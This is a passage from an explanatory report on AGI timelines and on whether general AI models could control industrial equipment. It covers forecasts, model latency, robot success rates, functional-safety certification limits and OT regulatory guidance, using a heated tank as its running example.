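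Patel considers the usual reply that AI companies only need to build an automated AI researcher, and millions of copies of it can then work out how to make machines learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could succeed where people have failed for decades. METR's findings at Anthropic have since strengthened the reply somewhat, because they suggest that AI can speed up AI research without learning as people do. They do not show that the research will solve the learning problem. Patel expects very rapid progress in the long term and is cautious only about the next few years.

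AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away. That December, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that they were dramatically changing programming. The two remarks are compatible, since programming can change within months even if the rest of human work takes a decade, though Twyman presents the second as a change of mind in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. Even if AGI takes the ten years Karpathy predicted, it would arrive around 2035, before a programmable logic controller (PLC) installed in 2026 is due for replacement.

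### Why the dates differ

Forecasters disagree partly because they use different definitions. The AI Futures Project's date of 2031 is for a system that can program, while the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is for one that outperforms top professionals in every desk job, so both could be correct. Metaculus's stricter question also requires a model-car task, which could add further delay. For the tank's owner, the relevant date is instead when a system can match a process operator and a control engineer, which could come years before it also matches the best lawyers and accountants.

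The panel's forecast date may also fall some time after the first AGI appears, because the question concerns when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. A system that a company keeps for internal use would not count, nor would one that costs six times as much as human labour, though either could matter to security. Questions about what a panel will later conclude are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, after readers found an error of this kind in how it had reported one question.

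The claim that "experts expect AGI in 2050" is also misleading, because that date assumes AGI will arrive before 2100. The median expert gave only an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, so the overall probability does not reach 50 percent until about 2057, if it rises evenly between the dates the panel gave.

Forecasters also choose between extending a trend and relying on judgement. The result of extending a trend depends heavily on the assumed starting point and speed, so the method is less objective than it seems. The next table shows, under four sets of assumptions, when AI could handle a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours.

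| Starting point in autumn 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 hours, on METR's tasks | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, on OpenAI's research tasks | Second half of 2030 | 2034 |

Only one of the four dates falls after 2031, but there are two reasons to be cautious about treating this as strong evidence against the late-arrival assumption. First, Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than these trends predict, which would push the date in the second row later. Second, the ability to complete a year-long software task is not the same as AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point in 2025 about METR's original study, arguing that the study contained little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive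 forecasts.

The scale may also be a problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. Going from one hour to two on METR's scale may be a much larger or smaller step than going from one week to two. The straight line on METR's chart is real, but it can't show how much of the distance to AGI remains.

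Forecasts based on judgement also have a poor record, with errors in both directions. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

In its 2026 survey, the institute also asked experts to predict the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

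In mathematics, too, AI may have advanced faster than experts expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems, and if the proof of it that Zvi reports is sound, it arrived about 14 years before 2040.

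All these surprises came in areas where a computer or an examiner can check the answer. They are good evidence that experts underestimate AI's progress on such tasks, but weaker evidence that AGI will arrive before 2050, because AGI must also do work that nobody can check in this way. Forecasters who expected rapid change across society have overestimated its speed. In the Dnes.bg article, Malcolm Murray, an expert in AI risk management, says that many people moved their dates later during 2025 as they saw how uneven AI's performance was and how slowly the real world changes.

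80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters. It finds that every group had moved its predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years, and that no group looks especially reliable. It concludes that expert opinion neither establishes nor rules out AGI before 2030. Planners therefore shouldn't base a design on any single date.

### From a forecast to the life of a PLC

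The panel's figures can still help the tank's owner if she converts them into the chance of AGI during the life of her equipment. The conversion takes one multiplication:

P(AGI by a given year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by that year, given that it comes before 2100)

The second factor is 50 percent for 2050, the conditional median, so the result is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40 percent. The panel also put the conditional chance at 25 percent by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065, which gives 20 and 60 percent. The other figures in the table assume that the probability rises evenly between these dates, starting from zero in 2026.

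| Year | What ends or falls in that year | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | The near term | About 8% |
| 2036 | A PLC from 2026 that lasts 10 years | About 15% |
| 2039 | The panel's lower quartile | 20% |
| 2041 | A PLC from 2026 that lasts 15 years | About 24% |
| 2050 | The panel's conditional median | 40% |
| 2056 | A PLC from 2026 that lasts 30 years | About 48% |

The late-arrival assumption looks reasonable in the first row and poor in the last. Both rows use the same forecast and differ only in how long the owner keeps the equipment. A PLC installed in 2028 would need to last 22 years to reach 2050, which is longer than NIST's typical range but well within the 30-year upper limit in OT Security Notes.

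If the 8 percent replaces the invented 40 percent in the earlier calculation, and the other two invented figures stay at 50 and 20 percent, the chance that AGI will control a plant by the end of 2031 falls from 4 percent to 0.8 percent. The chance that some attacker could use AGI by then might still approach 8 percent.

None of these figures is precise. The 80 percent is the median of the experts' answers to one question and 2050 is the median of their answers to another, and the product of two medians need not equal the answer that the median expert would give. Suppose a panel has only three members:

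| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40 percent, as it does for the real panel, but the median of the three experts' own overall forecasts is only 16 percent. Other combinations of answers would push the true figure above 40 percent. The error would be small if the experts largely agreed, but Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. The institute could remove this error by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

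## Whether a general model can run a physical process

Today's general-purpose models are much too slow for an aircraft's inner control loop, and the robots they drive still fail often at delicate handwork. But neither problem stops them from choosing setpoints for a slow process or writing a controller's program. These models provide the best evidence on speed and skill for judging the capability claim, which is that AGI will be too slow or too undependable to control anything, even if it arrives while a plant's equipment is still in service.

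### How long an answer takes

Suppose a model takes 4 seconds to answer. The tank can warm by at most 2 °C in that time, because its heater adds no more than 0.5 °C per second. A flight controller that runs 100 cycles a second would miss 400 of them. A rough test of whether a model is fast enough is:

longest tolerable delay = distance to the limit ÷ fastest rate of change

For the tank, this again gives 30 seconds from 80 °C and 2 seconds from 94 °C. A cautious engineer would allow much less time, since a thermometer's reading lags behind the liquid's temperature and a heater keeps giving off heat after the power goes off.

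Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how long cloud models take to return their first piece of text. It switched off reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models do before answering, and asked only for the word "OK". With a prompt of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took about 1.3 seconds and GPT-6.1 Sol took about 2.3. With 850,000 tokens, they took 17 and 15 seconds. A model that reread years of tank temperatures before every decision would therefore be much slower than one given a short summary.

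Reasoning adds far more delay. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's flagship takes 2.46 seconds to begin its answer on the lowest reasoning setting, where it scores 46 on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index. The highest setting scores 53, but Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a wait of 214 seconds. If the heater were stuck at full power, the tank would trip about three minutes before that answer began.

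Running a model on site removes the network delay, but the on-site computer is usually less powerful. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) describes a language model running on a small processor of the kind a satellite might carry. The average wait for its first visible word was 16 seconds on one task and 29 on another, over 20 attempts at each. The paper calls such delays unsuitable for time-critical closed-loop control. The image detector took only 2 to 3 percent of the total time, so the paper recommends that software needing to act quickly use the detector's output directly and leave the written explanation for people.

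| Model and setting | Wait for an answer | Most the tank could warm from 80 °C | Cycles missed at 100 per second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, cloud, no reasoning | 1.32 s | 0.7 °C | 132 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra, cloud, low reasoning | 2.46 s | 1.2 °C | 246 | Artificial Analysis |
| Local language model, slower task | 28.8 s | 14.4 °C | About 2,900 | *SAT-Edge-Agent* |
| GPT-6 Astra, cloud, maximum reasoning | 214 s | Trips after 30 s | About 21,000 | Artificial Analysis |

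These are typical times, but a controller needs a guaranteed maximum. Epoch AI suspects that much of the variation in its measurements came from queues and routing at the cloud provider, which a plant's owner cannot control. Response times vary for local models too. *ARID* (2026) describes a small model that extracts information from maintenance work orders. Loading part of the model from disk added 1.5 seconds to the median response time. Keeping that part in memory avoided the delay, but *ARID* cautions that its measurements do not guarantee a worst-case time.

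### Faster models for robots

Robot makers have worked hardest on this problem, because a robot that pauses to compute may drop what it is holding. Their main tool is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *ActionFlow* (2025) reported that typical VLA models run at 3 to 5 control steps per second on a robot's own computer, but smooth movement needs 20 to 30.

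Less than a year later, *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open VLA models on two small computers. On NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, which is built for robots, one call to a model took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. Ten of the 19 configurations could supply the 20 movements per second that the test's simulated robot used.

Response time depended mostly on how many steps a model took to produce its output. Model size explained at most 15 percent of the variation. VLA-0, which generates its movements as 208 tokens, one after another, was 53 times slower than a model of similar size that refines a whole batch of movements together. This matters for forecasts because engineers can change how a model produces its output without making it less general. Better software alone made one model, π0.5, 7.2 times faster on the Jetson.

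Batches can also make a robot look more responsive than it is. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, π0.5 returned 50 movements per call, or 2.5 seconds of motion at 20 movements per second. The robot can keep moving while it waits for the next batch, but *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) explains that the model computes that batch from the camera image taken when the request began. With a measured delay of 150 milliseconds, the image is three movements old when the batch arrives. This may not matter with laundry on a table, but it could if a person steps in front of the arm.

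Hardware also makes a large difference. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 32 calls per second on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, though its timing leaves out preparing the camera images and communicating with the robot. In *EcoVLA* (2026), four of five models missed a 20-per-second target when they ran only on an older Jetson. Even the fastest model on Xu's list takes 77 milliseconds per call, so it would miss seven cycles of the flight loop each time. Computing a batch of commands ahead wouldn't solve that, because the controller has to respond to gusts that occur after the batch is computed.

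### Dividing the work into layers

The usual solution is to let a slow general model choose goals and leave the movements to faster programs. Figure AI's *Helix*, from a company that makes humanoid robots, puts the trade-off simply: models that understand images and language are general but not fast, while the networks that drive robots are fast but not general. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes how its newer robot combines them:

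1. A planner receives an instruction such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", interprets the scene and produces a goal.
2. An action policy combines that goal with data from cameras, fingertips and joints, and computes a target position for every joint 200 times a second.
3. A body controller turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second, and keeps the robot balanced.

The planner in the first Helix produced 7 to 9 goals per second, according to Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*. At 8 per second, the action policy would compute 25 sets of joint targets for every goal, and the body controller would issue five commands for every set. If a new goal is late, the robot still has the previous one to follow and a controller to keep it upright.

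The body controller in Helix 02 is also a neural network, which Figure AI trained in simulation to replace 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Google DeepMind recommends a more conservative arrangement in *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), its documentation for a VLA model that runs on the robot itself. It advises users to keep low-level controllers for balance, force and avoiding collisions, and to add safety mechanisms suited to the hardware.

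DeepMind sells the planner separately. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), it watches live video, calls a VLA model or another control program as a tool, and decides when to start the next step. It identified the moment of a key event with 91.3 percent accuracy, and its estimates were off by 0.96 seconds on average. It was much less accurate at judging how far a task had progressed, assigning video frames to the correct one of five stages 57.4 percent of the time. Both results come from the company's own tests.

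The heated tank needs only two layers. A robot also needs an action policy to turn images into movements, but the tank's temperature is already a number and its heater accepts a number. A general model could therefore take over supervisory control, above the existing PLC, without any new machinery.

However, the layers need separate computing power. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) reports that when a language model and a robot's motor control shared one AI processor, the motor controller missed 74 percent of its deadlines because it had to wait for each of the model's long calculations to finish. Faster memory reduced the figure only to 72 percent. The tank's owner avoids this problem by leaving the loop on its own PLC, but could reintroduce it by buying one device that runs both the loop and the model.

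### What the robots can do

Response time is only part of physical control, since a robot can move on time and still miss the object. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which controls humanoids as well as two-armed machines. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports success rates from DeepMind's charts.

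| Robot and hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Picking objects off a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Picking objects off the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid, five-fingered SharpaWave hand | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
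| Apollo humanoid, five-fingered SharpaWave hand | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo humanoid, five-fingered SharpaWave hand | Tying a trash bag | 44% |

Screwing in a bulb is presumably harder than removing one because the robot first has to line up the thread. The results for the SharpaWave hand are all multiples of 4 percent, which would fit 25 attempts at each task. If there were 25 attempts, the true success rate for tying the bag could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 63 percent.

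Robots also do worse outside the conditions they trained in. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the previous model's average progress score was 0.83 on familiar tasks and 0.54 when it had to perform new kinds of movement. The July 2026 on-device model adapts to new robots much better than its predecessor. With a few hours of training data per task, it succeeded 53.3 percent of the time on one unfamiliar robot and 75.6 percent on another, compared with 6.7 and 33.3 percent for the older version.

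Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, has perhaps the best evidence of general skill. In *π0.7* (2026), the company claims that a single model matches specialised versions on dexterous tasks and can attempt tasks missing from its training data. The Decoder reports that the model folded T-shirts on a two-armed industrial robot with 80 percent success, although the company had collected no folding data for that robot.

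A general model's performance can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. BusinessGhana, reposting a TechCrunch article, describes an early test in which a robot using an air fryer succeeded 5 percent of the time. After the researchers spent about half an hour rewording the instructions, the success rate rose to 95 percent. This is encouraging for teaching robots without retraining them, but such sensitivity to wording would worry a plant engineer, who needs the same behaviour whether operators write "shut the valve" or "close it".

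Figure AI's best-known demonstration is a four-minute video in which Helix 02 unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 actions. The Decoder notes that the company gives no error rates or number of attempts. If each action succeeded independently 99 percent of the time and any failure ruined the sequence, the robot would complete it about 54 percent of the time. Helix 02 can recover from some mistakes, so its actual success rate may be higher, but one video isn't enough to tell how much higher.

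These robots have also begun commercial work. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence found that they became faster and more reliable with each model from π0 to π0.6, though its remote staff still had to help. At the tank's factory, a robot with these abilities might fetch a tool or press a button, but the owner would be unwise to let it replace a failed thermometer while the tank was hot.

### Language models at the heater

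The experiment closest to the running example used two small laboratory heaters. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, asked language models to hold the heaters' average temperature at a setpoint while a fan constantly cooled one of them. The model proposed a power level for each heater, and other prompts checked whether the proposal was physically possible and would bring the temperature closer to the setpoint. If the proposal failed a check, the model tried again.

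None of the language models beat a conventional PID controller, which needs only a few sums per cycle. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for the PID controller. The gap was wider in a simulated copy of the equipment, where GPT-3.5 averaged 0.62 degrees and the PID controller 0.21. GPT-4o, a newer model, averaged 0.82 degrees in simulation, and two Llama models running on a local graphics card averaged 1.88 and 2.12.

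The delay was harder to manage on real equipment. Across 53 responses, GPT-3.5 took 34 seconds on average and 73 at most. While it worked on a proposal, the heaters kept following the previous command and the temperature kept changing. By the next check, the readings no longer matched the proposal, which led to more attempts and a longer wait. In simulation, the researchers paused the process for 30 seconds at each decision, and the average response fell to 12 seconds. An owner can't pause the tank, so the test on real heaters is a better guide to actual use.

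The models also made basic physics errors. One model split the power equally although one heater was already hotter, and another ignored heat lost to the air. In one calculation, the temperature should have risen about half a degree over 27 seconds, but the model predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. A current model could write a short program to do the heat calculation, so the physics errors may be weak evidence of what is possible now. With any model, the process can still change during the wait for a response, although this problem shrinks as responses get faster.

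Vyas and Mercangöz also tested planning by asking models to find a route from a fault back to normal operation in 180 random diagrams of operating states and the permitted moves between them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found a valid route within five corrections, usually in 2 to 4 seconds, while a small Llama model succeeded on only 30 percent of the largest diagrams. But the diagrams did not come from real plants, and a textbook search algorithm finds the shortest route in such a diagram almost instantly. A general model would be more useful for the earlier step of working out from alarms and manuals which moves are possible.

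Other researchers have moved from planning towards live control. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that at first planned production in advance and could not react when conditions changed. A later version issued new commands in response to events on the production line. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few worked examples and asked it to control heating and cooling in buildings. According to Vyas and Mercangöz, it matched controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score.

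In *LLM4PLC* (2024), Fakih and colleagues tested language models on writing controller code. The models wrote programs for PLCs from plain-language descriptions, then corrected them using error messages from compilers and a formal verification tool. This raised the share of successful programs from 47 to 72 percent. More than a quarter still failed, but a failed compilation only delays the engineer a few minutes, whereas a failed command to the heater may ruin a batch. The more serious risk is a program that passes every check and does the wrong thing, perhaps because the description left something out.

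### Narrow controllers on real plants

Learned controllers have already run demanding equipment, but the successful ones were built for narrow tasks. The fastest worked on a tokamak, a machine that uses magnets to confine extremely hot gas for fusion research. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator and ran it on a real tokamak in Lausanne, where it adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The researchers kept this network small enough to run at that speed and used a larger one only during training. Machine learning can therefore be fast enough for almost any control loop, though a large general model may not be.

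DeepMind's system for cooling Google's data centres had far more time for each decision. In the version Google described in 2018, a cloud program collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the best. A local control system checked the choice against limits set by the operators before applying it. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 percent. GPT-6 Astra could answer within that five-minute interval even at its maximum reasoning setting, but its answer might not be a good one.

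In early 2022, a reinforcement learning controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, ran part of a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional automatic control did not work well enough. This is a more useful precedent for the tank's owner than the tokamak, because the controller ran for weeks in a working plant instead of for seconds in a research machine. However, it was Yokogawa's own trial and covered only one section of one plant.

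| Case | What engineers had to supply | What a general model might take over |
|---|---|---|
| Tokamak | An accurate simulator and a scoring rule for each plasma shape | Writing simulator code and scoring rules |
| Data-centre cooling | Sensor records from the building, prediction models and safety limits | Preparing data, building the models and drafting limits for operators to review |
| Chemical plant | A model of the process for training, and tests before live operation | Building and updating that model, and designing the tests |

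Conventional controllers need much of the same work. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) lists choosing a model of the process, writing down objectives and limits, tuning the controller and testing it against disturbances. Engineers often have to repeat some of this when equipment ages or someone upgrades a sensor. A general model could do a large part of that work and leave a small, fast controller to run the equipment, so the general model wouldn't need to answer in a tenth of a millisecond.

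A general model couldn't learn from manuals how a particular plant behaves. Scale on a tank's heater, a sticky valve or a poorly placed thermometer shows up only in measurements. The model would still need data from the plant or permission to run tests on it, some of which would interrupt production.

### Where speed and skill are the limit

The tasks fall into three groups, depending on whether a general model lacks speed, physical skill or neither.

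| Task | Time available | Main technical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a tokamak's coils | 0.1 ms | Speed |
| Inner control loop of an aircraft | 10 ms | Speed |
| Replacing the tank's PLC | 100 ms as designed, though the liquid could usually wait for seconds | Speed, unless the owner accepts a slower loop |
| Screwing in a bulb or replacing a thermometer | Fractions of a second for each movement | Physical skill |
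| Choosing the tank's setpoint | Minutes to hours | Neither |
| Adjusting data-centre cooling | 5 minutes | Neither |
| Writing or tuning a PLC program | No fixed deadline | Neither |

The last three rows give little support to the late-arrival assumption. A model might still choose badly there, but an AGI that matched skilled control engineers would by definition choose about as well as they do. Whether anyone could prove it dependable enough is a separate problem. In the rows where speed is the limit, the model would be too slow to control the process directly, but it could still write or train the fast controller.

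A fault can also turn a slow task into a fast one. Mertoguno and colleagues note that conventional controllers work only within the conditions they were designed for, and that a strong gust can push an aircraft outside them while its software is still working correctly. A general model's breadth would be most valuable then, when there would be the least time to use it. If the heater were stuck on with the tank at 94 °C, there would be 2 seconds before the trip. GPT-6 Sol, which typically takes 1.3 seconds, would just have time to respond, but GPT-6 Astra, which takes 2.5, would not.

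## Whether operators can approve it, and what they already connect

Nobody can show by testing alone that a language model is dependable enough for a safety function such as the tank's emergency trip, and security agencies in seven countries advise against using one that way. But most of a plant's control equipment doesn't need such proof, so an owner can often connect AI to it without anyone else's permission. Surveys from 2026 suggest that some already have. The capability claim is therefore strong for safety functions but weak for ordinary control. For ordinary control, the late-arrival assumption depends mainly on whether operators and regulators choose to keep AGI away from the equipment.

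### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. The main international standard for it, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. A level applies to a single safety function, not a whole plant. At the tank, the function is to cut the heater's power at 95 °C. The owner chooses its level after working out how badly an overheated tank could hurt people and how often the trip will have to act.

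For a trip that has to act once a year or less, the measure is the chance that it fails on demand. For equipment that acts continuously, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Chance of failing on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free testing that would show the hourly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
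| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The last column comes from a short calculation. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, then:

P(no failures in *T* hours) = e^(−λ*T*)

When λ is 3/*T*, this probability is about 5 percent. So after *T* hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*T*. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, they need 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. If the engineers then repair the fault, strictly speaking they have to restart the count, because the repaired system is a new one.

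### Why aircraft can pass and language models can't

Two papers from 1993 set out this limit for conventional software. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, also rejected the workaround of having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Voting gives the necessary improvement only if the versions fail independently, and testing for independence would take just as long. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as good development practice and experience with earlier products, and found that it could not make up such a large shortfall.

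Bloomfield and Rushby apply the argument to airliners, whose designers aim for no catastrophic failure in the service life of all planes of one type, or about one failure in a billion hours. They use a looser rule than the 95 percent bound. After *n* hours without failure, and with no other information, the odds of another *n* hours without failure are about even. Even on this rule, the test would take around 115,000 years, or more than 100 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

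Regulators still certify airliners because the evidence includes much more than tests, and the airliners' safety record justifies this practice. Engineers first study how the system was designed and built until they are confident that it contains few faults or none. If they are 95 percent confident that it has none, *n* hours of testing without a failure make another 10*n* hours without one likely.

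They can also build up the evidence in stages. A system that must eventually last a billion hours may need to last only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few copies are in service, and 10,000 hours of testing would support that. Ten copies running at once could finish the test in about six weeks. Each year of service without a failure then adds evidence for the next year. Koopman, the specialist in self-driving cars, criticises this method when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when engineers start with well-founded confidence in the design.

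The result depends mostly on the initial confidence. Anyone who is 95 percent sure that a system contains no faults is already at least 95 percent sure, before running any tests, that no such fault will ever make it fail.

Engineers can gain that confidence in the tank's PID program by comparing each of its few lines with a written specification. A neural network has no equivalent lines to check. Its developers arrive at its behaviour by experimenting on a large set of examples, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody yet understands the result well enough to vouch for it. The owner then has only the 3/*T* bound.

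General-purpose models make this harder still, because an owner who buys a finished model can't choose its training data the way engineers who train their own network can. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a partial substitute, which is to repeat a request with irrelevant details changed and compare the answers. The tank's owner might, for example, rename the tank or reorder the sensor readings and check that the recommended setpoint stays the same. They admit that this is weak evidence, suitable only for modest claims. They also warn that the usual AI benchmarks are not statistically valid tests, which need a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use.

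Software updates also limit the evidence, because past operating hours count only while the system stays the same. If a vendor replaced its cloud model every three months, one tank would run for about 2,200 hours with each version, which would show only that failures are rarer than one in about 730 hours. The owner would need nearly 14,000 identical tanks to demonstrate the hourly failure rate required for SIL 3 before the next update. She could ask the vendor to freeze the model, but any security flaws in it would then remain.

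An AGI would face the same limit, because the bound depends on hours of evidence, not on the system's intelligence. For general-purpose AI and AGI, Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on resilience, meaning tolerating some failures and recovering from them. This could work for a spoiled batch in the tank, but they caution that it does not directly apply where a failure would be irreversible.

### Reducing what the owner has to prove

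Large fleets gather evidence quickly. If 100,000 self-driving cars each drove for an hour a day, they would accumulate 30 million hours in 300 days. A thousand identical tanks running day and night would need 3.4 years to match that. But plants are rarely identical, and hours on a clean new tank reveal little about one with a heater coated in scale and a slow thermometer.

Simulation is faster still when decisions are infrequent. A model that chooses a setpoint every hour needs only 30 million answers to cover 30 million simulated hours. At GPT-6 Astra's lowest reasoning setting, which takes about 2.5 seconds to begin an answer, 100 copies could finish in roughly nine days if the answers were short. The simulator is the difficult part. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a valid test needs a faithful copy of the real environment, realistic situations in realistic proportions and a reliable way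 to mark each result. If the simulated thermometer never sticks, for example, the test can't show how the model would respond to a real one that does.

A separate trip usually helps more, because the AI then needs much less proof. Suppose the AI makes one dangerous choice in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴ per hour at one choice an hour, and the trip meets SIL 3, so that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The tank then overheats at a rate of at most:

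10⁻⁴ dangerous setpoints per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The combination reaches the hourly figure for SIL 3, although the AI alone falls far short of it. By the same calculation as before, the owner can show an error rate below one in 10,000 by recording 30,000 consecutive decisions, none of them dangerous. At one decision an hour, this takes 3.4 years instead of 3,400, and combining the records of ten similar tanks could shorten it to about four months.

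The multiplication is valid only if the trip fails independently of the AI, which would not be the case if the AI could edit the trip's logic or supply its temperature readings. A trip also protects only against hazards its designers foresaw, and this one would not act if the tank got too cold.

Safety standards reflect this division of labour. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, lets an owner use an uncertified controller if the safety analysis assumes it will fail dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An owner could treat a general model as another uncertified controller and rely on the trip for protection, but she would still need some evidence for the failure rate she assumed.

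The standard for replacing a person can be lower still. Safety analyses commonly assume an operator will fail to respond correctly to about one alarm in ten. Thirty realistic drills without an error would be enough to support the same figure for an AI.

An AI that writes the controller's program may avoid the testing problem altogether. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it doesn't matter how a design was produced if trusted tools can verify it. The approval then covers the program, not the AI that wrote it. This fails if the design is too unusual for the tools to analyse, but they should easily be able to analyse a program for the tank.

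### What the authorities advise

In their joint guidance, CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. This warning covers only safety decisions. For other kinds of control, the agencies recommend limiting what AI may do without a person in the loop, because of both safety and delay.

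The agencies accept some AI near the equipment. Their examples at Purdue level 1 include controllers that run small, pre-trained models to balance loads or maintain a known safe state. They also expect vendors to sell more devices with built-in AI for "engineering and modifying control". Their guidance, which is voluntary, advises owners to require vendors to disclose such features, to ask whether the device can work without an internet connection, and to keep the ability to switch the AI off.

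Much of the guidance relies on people to catch the AI's mistakes, and that is its weakest point. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a well-known tendency for people either to ignore automation or to trust it completely. People can also misread a fault while the correct information is in front of them. In 1989, the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 was failing, and the pilots shut down the right one. Smoke had filled the cabin, which on earlier versions of the plane would have suggested a fault in the right engine. Several instruments showed that the fault was in the left engine, but the pilots kept to their first explanation, and 47 people died in the crash. An operator who approves an AI's setpoints could make the same kind of mistake even if every reading on the screen is correct.

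The agencies also want every process that uses AI to have a fallback, either conventional automation or manual control. Manual control may be hard to sustain. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a SANS survey of 696 practitioners, of whom only 15 percent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Another 40 percent did not know. The question was about losing the whole control system, which is much worse than losing an AI. If the AI at the tank failed, the PLC would keep holding the last setpoint, as long as the owner had not removed the PLC when she installed the AI.

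Technical standards give owners little help so far. CISA and its partners say that international AI standards mostly concern IT, and the three they list from ETSI, a European standards body, all cover cybersecurity. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above, but fault correction is a much narrower use than controlling a process. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses AI in safety functions but sets no requirements that an owner could certify against.

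The EU AI Act goes further because it is law. It classes AI systems as high-risk when they serve as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies that supply such systems must manage the risks, document the design, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Plants keep equipment for a long time, so some AI from 2026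 or 2027 could stay exempt for years.

The Act's scope is also uncertain in borderline cases. It counts a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, which might include an AI that sets the pressure in a water main. But the examples in the Act's preamble are protective devices, such as pressure monitors and fire alarm controls. A supplier could argue that software for cutting a pumping station's electricity bill has no safety role, even if it also changes the pressure in the main.

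### What operators have connected

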